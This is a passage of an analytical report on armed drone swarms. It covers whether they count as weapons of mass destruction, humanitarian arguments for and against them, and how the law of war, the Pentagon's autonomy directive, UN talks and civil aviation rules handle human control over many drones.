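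These results don't contradict RAND's. People may stay calm about losing machines, yet lose control of an exchange that machines conduct for them.

A clash between drones need not threaten nuclear peace. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Small flying drones are unlikely to remove that ability, for instance by finding submarines at sea. A smaller danger is that a swarm strays into a neighbouring country and draws it into the war. Kallenborn worries about this because, unlike a fixed automatic gun, a drone that can both move and choose targets could cross a border and attack the wrong target.

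### Are some swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn's best-known claim is that some swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. In his 2020 study, he limits this to swarms that are armed, move on their own and choose their own targets. The abstract of his later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, describes drone swarms in general as new weapons of mass destruction, which is harder to defend.

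Definitions are little help, because the US government alone has used 20 different ones. Kallenborn therefore asks why people treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differently from others, and whether the same reasons apply to swarms. The last column of the table applies them to a mass launch:

| Reason | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Armed, fully autonomous swarm, according to Kallenborn | Same drones without coordination |
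|---|---|---|---|
| Can cause mass casualties | Yes | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if there are enough |
| Can't adequately spare civilians | Yes | Yes, with current technology | Yes |
| Harm people in unusual ways, such as disease or radiation | Yes | No | No |

The last two columns barely differ, which suggests that the danger comes from numbers and autonomy, not from swarming. Kallenborn accepts part of this point, writing that his conclusion implies that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify.

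His evidence that swarms can grow large also has little to do with coordination. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he cites Intel's progress from flying 100 drones together in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. Those drones flew in light shows, so they are evidence that a company can fly more than 2,000 drones at once, but not that the drones can divide targets among themselves.

Coordination would make an attack more efficient, but by less than people often assume. If 100 drones each pick one of 100 military vehicles at random, some will choose the same vehicle, and together they will target about 63. A perfectly coordinated swarm would target all 100. An attacker whose drones don't coordinate could make up the difference by sending more of them.

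Kallenborn rejects definitions of weapons of mass destruction based only on the amount of damage, because they would include large conventional explosives. As a rule of thumb, he suggests a threshold of 1,000 drones, each carrying about as much explosive as a hand grenade, but says that proper modelling is needed to replace it.

His case therefore depends mainly on whether the drones can tell soldiers from civilians. He concedes that if people control the targeting, a swarm is morally no different from any other long-range munition, and that better software might one day let the drones make the distinction themselves. A swarm could then stop being a weapon of mass destruction after a software update. That would be unusual for such a weapon, and very hard for an inspector to verify.

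Viveros Álvarez goes further, arguing that no operator could meaningfully control thousands of drones, so a swarm of that size would be inherently indiscriminate. Her argument is persuasive for a swarm that hunts for people in a city, but less so for one allowed to attack only warships in a closed stretch of sea. Commanders can control a weapon by limiting where, when and against what it operates, even if they can't supervise each drone.

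Choussat (2026) argues that the need to spare civilians restrains only attackers who care about it. In his view, telling friend from foe on a battlefield still requires people, but an attacker willing to kill indiscriminately does not need to make that distinction. He concludes that drones suited to mass killing could arrive before drones that can fight a war unaided. The reasoning is sound, but an indiscriminate attack also needs no coordination, so this is again an argument about cheap autonomous weapons rather than swarms.

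Kallenborn and Choussat disagree about defences. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market and concludes that swarms would be a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons. Choussat replies, in effect, that defences work locally but can't cover a whole city. Neither has test results that settle the question. In the online discussion of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, one reader doubts that such weapons will ever become an ordinary commodity and argues that armed groups would have to weigh the risk of leaks and overwhelming retaliation. Another replies that small, mobile groups might have less to fear from retaliation.

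The label could bring swarms under some existing treaties, but it might also increase support for war. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, rising to 63% if its government used chemical weapons on its people. The question named chemical weapons specifically, so the poll can't show how people would respond to a drone attack, whatever the drones were called.

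### The humanitarian case for swarms

Armed drones can also harm fewer civilians than the weapons an army would otherwise use. A drone can watch a building, wait for a family to leave and turn away at the last moment, whereas an artillery crew may never see its target and can't call back a shell. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, objects that armed forces and arms companies play down the dangers by presenting autonomous weapons as "precise and clean". That is a fair criticism of the advertising, but each claimed benefit is still worth testing separately.

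Coordination helps most with closer observation. Several drones can look at a suspected target from different sides at once, whereas a single drone would have to fly round it. If their errors are independent, requiring three of ten drones to agree removes nearly all false alarms. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots might eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do. In Kallenborn's summary, Arkin reasons that robots could have better sensors, combine more information and avoid anger and some human biases. Kallenborn replies that freedom from anger or bias is useful only once a robot's judgement approaches a person's, which he did not expect soon.

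Arkin also argues that a robot can hold its fire when in doubt, because it doesn't have to protect its own life. Kallenborn doubts this, since robots are valuable too. His objection applies to an expensive aircraft but not to a $3,000 drone, which a commander can afford to lose while it takes a closer look. A single cheap drone has this advantage too, but a swarm can continue the mission if it loses the drone that went closer.

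Larger swarms are harder to recall. Suppose an operator sends a stop order five times to 100 drones. If 40% of messages are lost, as in Phillips and colleagues' field tests, and losses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one drone misses every copy. Sending the order ten times cuts this to about 1%, and drones that repeat the order to their neighbours can reduce it further. Jamming could still block every copy, so recall is dependable only if drones also break off when they stop receiving messages.

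Small warheads reduce the danger to people nearby, but by less than their weight suggests, because the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive. Ignoring fragments, a drone with a 1 kg charge endangers about 27% of the area that a shell with a 7 kg charge does. If a commander sends ten such drones to make sure of hitting the target, and they explode in different places, they endanger 2.7 times the area that the single shell would.

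Drones also keep soldiers out of danger, which is a humanitarian gain. One pilot with one drone already achieves most of that gain, and a swarm mainly reduces the number of pilots near the front. But Lin-Greenberg's argument that drones make the use of force more frequent also applies to swarms. If swarms halved the civilian harm from each attack but armies attacked three times as often, total civilian harm would rise by 50%.

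## Rules on human control: what law and policy require of a swarm

The law of war applies to swarm attacks as it does to any other attack, but no treaty sets out how much control people must keep over weapons that choose their own targets. US policy requires human judgment but does not require a person to approve each strike. In November 2026, states agreed to work on international rules for two more years and left open whether those rules would be binding. Most of these texts deal with a single weapon or a single attack, which leaves gaps when many drones decide together.

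### One attack under existing law

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places duties on the people who plan and order an attack, whatever weapon they use. The three main duties are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

Suppose a commander sends ten drones to destroy four rocket launchers near a village. Under the duty of distinction, the drones may attack the launchers but not the farm lorries parked beside them. If the software chooses the targets, the commander needs good reason to expect that it can tell launchers from lorries in this village. A detector that works well in an empty desert may be unlawful to use here, because false alarms increase with the number of civilian objects.

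Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The law sets no ratio, and whether an attack is proportionate can change within seconds. Destroying a working launcher may justify some risk to the house next door. Once the launcher is burning, a second drone that dives at it puts the same house at risk for almost no gain. Coordination can make it easier to obey the law, because drones that report the first hit to each other can break off, while drones that were only launched together will carry on.

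The attacker must also take precautions, such as verifying targets and calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. In a swarm, the drone that could detect a problem may not be the one attacking. If drone 3 films children leaving the house while drone 7 is diving, drone 7 has to receive a warning in time. If the software recognises only vehicles, drone 3 will not send a warning. It is an open question how far a commander is responsible for acting on pictures that a drone recorded but no person saw.

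Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. The United States has not joined but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Reviewers of a swarm must decide whether the weapon is one drone or the whole group with its software. Tests of ten drones may not be enough to approve 100, since group size can change behaviour, as it did in Verdoucq and colleagues' simulations.

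### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A commander who chooses the area and the type of target, then leaves the attack to software, may be exercising enough judgment to comply.

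The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. If an operator orders ten drones to attack the column of tanks crossing a bridge, the drones are semi-autonomous even if they divide the tanks among themselves by auction. If the order is to attack any tank within a 5 km box, as in Kupriienko's kill-box mission, they are autonomous. They remain autonomous even if the operator can stop them, because they don't need approval to attack.

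Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get new input from an operator. The officials also check the plans for tests against a realistic enemy, the risk to anything that isn't a target, and the legal review.

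Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment rather than people as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend other drones, with the same limit on targets;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

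The exemption for protecting drones matters for swarms because two automated forces could provoke each other. A swarm built to shoot down drones that attack its members might not need senior review, provided an operator could intervene. But a review ought to examine whether the operator could intervene in time.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

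The directive doesn't mention swarms. The closest it comes is requiring testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from the interaction of many parts. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially. That list doesn't include the number of drones, so an army might increase a swarm from ten to 100 without a new review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating a whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would suit a swarm better, because one drone may find a target, two others confirm it and a fourth attack.

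CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. No revised text appears to be public.

Other US documents suggest that the new version could allow more autonomy. In April the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The guidance now describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational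 decisions. These statements can both be true because the official was describing current practice.

A Senate draft of the 2027 defence act would set firmer limits and write the directive's review process into law, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. If the Pentagon published these reports, they could provide the accident record that armed swarms now lack. The House version requires less and leaves more to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

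Even if the Senate version passes, "manual control" will be hard to apply to a swarm, because a person can take over and fly one drone by hand, but not 50. The equivalent for a swarm would have to be a simple order that every drone can safely obey at once, such as to stop attacking and fly to separate landing places.

### Thirteen years of UN talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so any member can block them.

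An expert group working under the treaty agreed in 2026 on elements of a possible set of rules. It concluded that complying with the law of war requires human judgment and control (Tom's Hardware, *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*). *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports late American and Russian changes to the text, which is dated 5 September. Because the group works by consensus, its text is good evidence that even states opposed to a treaty accept some need for human control. It is weaker evidence of what they mean by control, since negotiators often reach consensus by choosing words that each side can interpret differently.

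The group's 2023 report had already suggested limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, but it gave no numbers for them. The limit on scale is the most relevant to swarms, because it could cover how many drones take part or how many attacks they make.

At a review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026, states had to decide what to do with the group's work. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the conference began. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail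 to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the negotiators finished after 4 a.m. on the Saturday.

States agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Human Rights Watch described it as "pushing the can down the road". The mandate goes further than another round of discussion because it commits the group to producing a text, but the states that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

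Votes in the UN General Assembly show wider support, partly because no state has a veto there. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. According to the Red Cross, 163 states support the call for negotiations that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved in October 2026. These resolutions aren't binding, and voting for one commits a government to much less than signing a treaty would.

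The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict, bans those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Its main reason is that commanders can't apply the law to an attack whose effects they can't foresee or limit. A swarm could fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons if its behaviour depended on interactions that nobody had tested. A swarm that attacked only warships at sea might be lawful under the restrictions.

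Supporters of a treaty have other reasons. Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The UN human rights office warns that weapons that target people could become more available to armed groups and criminals, and questions who would be accountable for attacks. Even Ukraine, whose forces use drone software in combat every day, was among the states that supported or were open to new rules, according to LB.ua.

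The United States and Russia have argued in earlier talks that existing law is sufficient. The United States has also argued that automation can spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. That is plausible for software that guides a drone to a target chosen by a person, and it is a reason to permit such software, but it doesn't justify having no limits on target selection. Opponents of a treaty argue more convincingly that it would be hard to verify, since a software update can change whether a drone waits for approval.

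The Greek site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere if they still cannot reach consensus. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008. Such a treaty can discourage other countries from using the weapons, but it binds only those that join. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined the landmine treaty.

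### Where people can exercise control

A commander can limit a swarm before launch, while it flies and by examining what it did afterwards. Each opportunity has a weakness that is particular to groups:

| Control | When | Example | What can go wrong in a swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Before launch | Rocket launchers only | Every drone makes the same recognition error |
| Area | Before launch | A box 2 km wide | A false positioning signal shifts the box for all of them |
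| Duration | Before launch | 20 minutes | Replacement drones inherit an old order |
| Number of attacks | Before launch | At most four | Groups that lose contact each make four |
| Approval or veto | In flight | Operator confirms each target | Jamming cuts the link, or too many requests arrive at once |
| Records | Afterwards | The pictures and messages behind each attack | A drone destroys its own records when it explodes |

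*Swarm Robotics* (2020), by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes ways for people to command a swarm as a group, for example by setting its goals or choosing among behaviours, instead of steering each robot. This fits the operator studies, in which one person could direct far more robots by giving orders to groups. But an operator who controls the group's goal doesn't necessarily know which drone will attack which object. A rule that requires "human control" should therefore specify whether it means command of the swarm or control of each attack.

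A simple rule, such as a limit on the number of attacks, can fail in a swarm when the drones lose contact with each other. Suppose ten drones are allowed four attacks in total and keep count by exchanging messages. If a ridge blocks messages between two groups of five, each group counts only its own attacks, and together they could make eight.

A safer method is to issue four permits before launch and give each to one drone. A drone without a permit can't attack. It can receive one from another drone, but the sender must delete its own copy before sending. If the message is lost, the permit is lost too, and the swarm makes three attacks instead of four. The total can never exceed four, however badly the radio works, unless a drone is faulty or an enemy has tampered with it. However, the drones holding permits may be on the wrong side of the ridge.

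Requiring an operator to approve each attack in flight gives people the most control over individual attacks, but it depends on a working link and enough time. A veto is easier to provide but gives much less control, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Reports from Ukraine often don't specify which of the two an operator has.

Records let investigators find out what went wrong, as they did after the Melbourne accident, and correct the other drones. An attack drone would need to send its records to another drone or to the ground before impact. The records also have to trace each decision across the group. If drone 2 labelled a bus as a troop carrier and drone 9 attacked it, drone 9's log might show only that it had carried out a valid order.

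### Why permission grows stale

A commander judges an attack by the scene as it looks at the time. The longer the drones wait, the less that judgment is worth. Suppose a launcher stands in an empty yard, and civilians arrive at random about once every two hours on average. The chance that nobody has arrived after t hours is e^(−t/2):

| Time since the commander last looked | Chance that nobody has arrived |
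|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 2 hours | 37% |
| 6 hours | 5% |

The two-hour average is invented, and a market square would fill much faster than a remote yard. The curve's shape is still useful because it shows that an approval that was sound at launch can be nearly worthless by the end of a long watch.

Battery life puts an accidental time limit on the orders given to today's quadcopters, because a drone that can fly for 30 minutes can't carry out an order that is two hours old. Longer flights weaken this protection, and a swarm that works in shifts removes it. If new drones take over every 20 minutes and copy the order from those they replace, the drone at each position will have been replaced 18 times after six hours. None of the drones overhead was in the air when the commander looked at the yard, yet all of them may still have permission to attack. Limiting how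 long each drone can operate would not prevent this. The time limit has to apply to the permission itself, and replacing a drone must not restart it.

A delay between selecting a target and attacking it also blurs the Pentagon's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. An operator may select a particular column of tanks, which makes the drones semi-autonomous. If they attack an hour later, some of those tanks may have left and other vehicles may have joined. Unless the drones have tracked each vehicle throughout, the software is now choosing targets that no operator selected.

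Constantly renewing permission would take too much of an operator's time. If an operator must check ten positions every six minutes and spends 30 seconds on each, the checks take up five minutes of every six. It makes more sense to let the drones watch without a time limit and require fresh approval only when one is about to attack. The operator then has to check only one scene, just before the attack. If jamming blocks the request, the drone keeps watching or returns to base. Armies may resist this rule because an enemy could then stop every attack with a jammer. A compromise would be to allow attacks without a link for the first few minutes after approval, with the time limit depending on how quickly civilians could enter the area.

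A Swedish trial shows how short such a period can be. Scaleout Systems, a Swedish AI company, supplied the software for an attack drone from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set the parameters beforehand, and a pilot stood by to take over. According to the headline of Amir's report, the parameters included a hand-drawn map.

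The drone chose its own target, but within limits set only about five minutes earlier. On the assumption used for the yard, the chance that a civilian had arrived in that time would be about 4%. The same limits would be much less adequate for a drone that circled all afternoon.

Tom's Hardware reports that the trial mission needed no communication, while Amir describes a continuous radio link. The drone may have had a link that it didn't need. Whether there is a link matters in combat, because a standby pilot can't stop the drone without one. The trial involved one drone at a test site, so it can't show whether several drones would have agreed on a target or noticed an approaching civilian.

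### Civil rules on one pilot and many drones

Civil aviation rules are unusual in limiting how many drones one person may fly. In the United States, section 107.35 of the federal aviation rules forbids one person to act as pilot of more than one small drone at a time. The FAA can waive this limit if the applicant shows that the flight will be safe, and light-show companies rely on such waivers. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. These would place more responsibility on the company operating the drones and let its staff oversee largely automated flights instead of piloting each drone.

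The European Union regulates drones by risk under Regulation 2019/947. Low-risk flights need no prior permission, but one pilot flying a group of drones normally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on an assessment of the danger to other aircraft and people on the ground.

In both places, a company that wants to fly 500 drones must first explain how it will keep them away from people. Armed forces don't need the same permission, because section 107.35 covers civil flights and the EU's aviation law excludes military ones. Militaries set their own safety rules, such as using standby pilots in the British trial in Wales.
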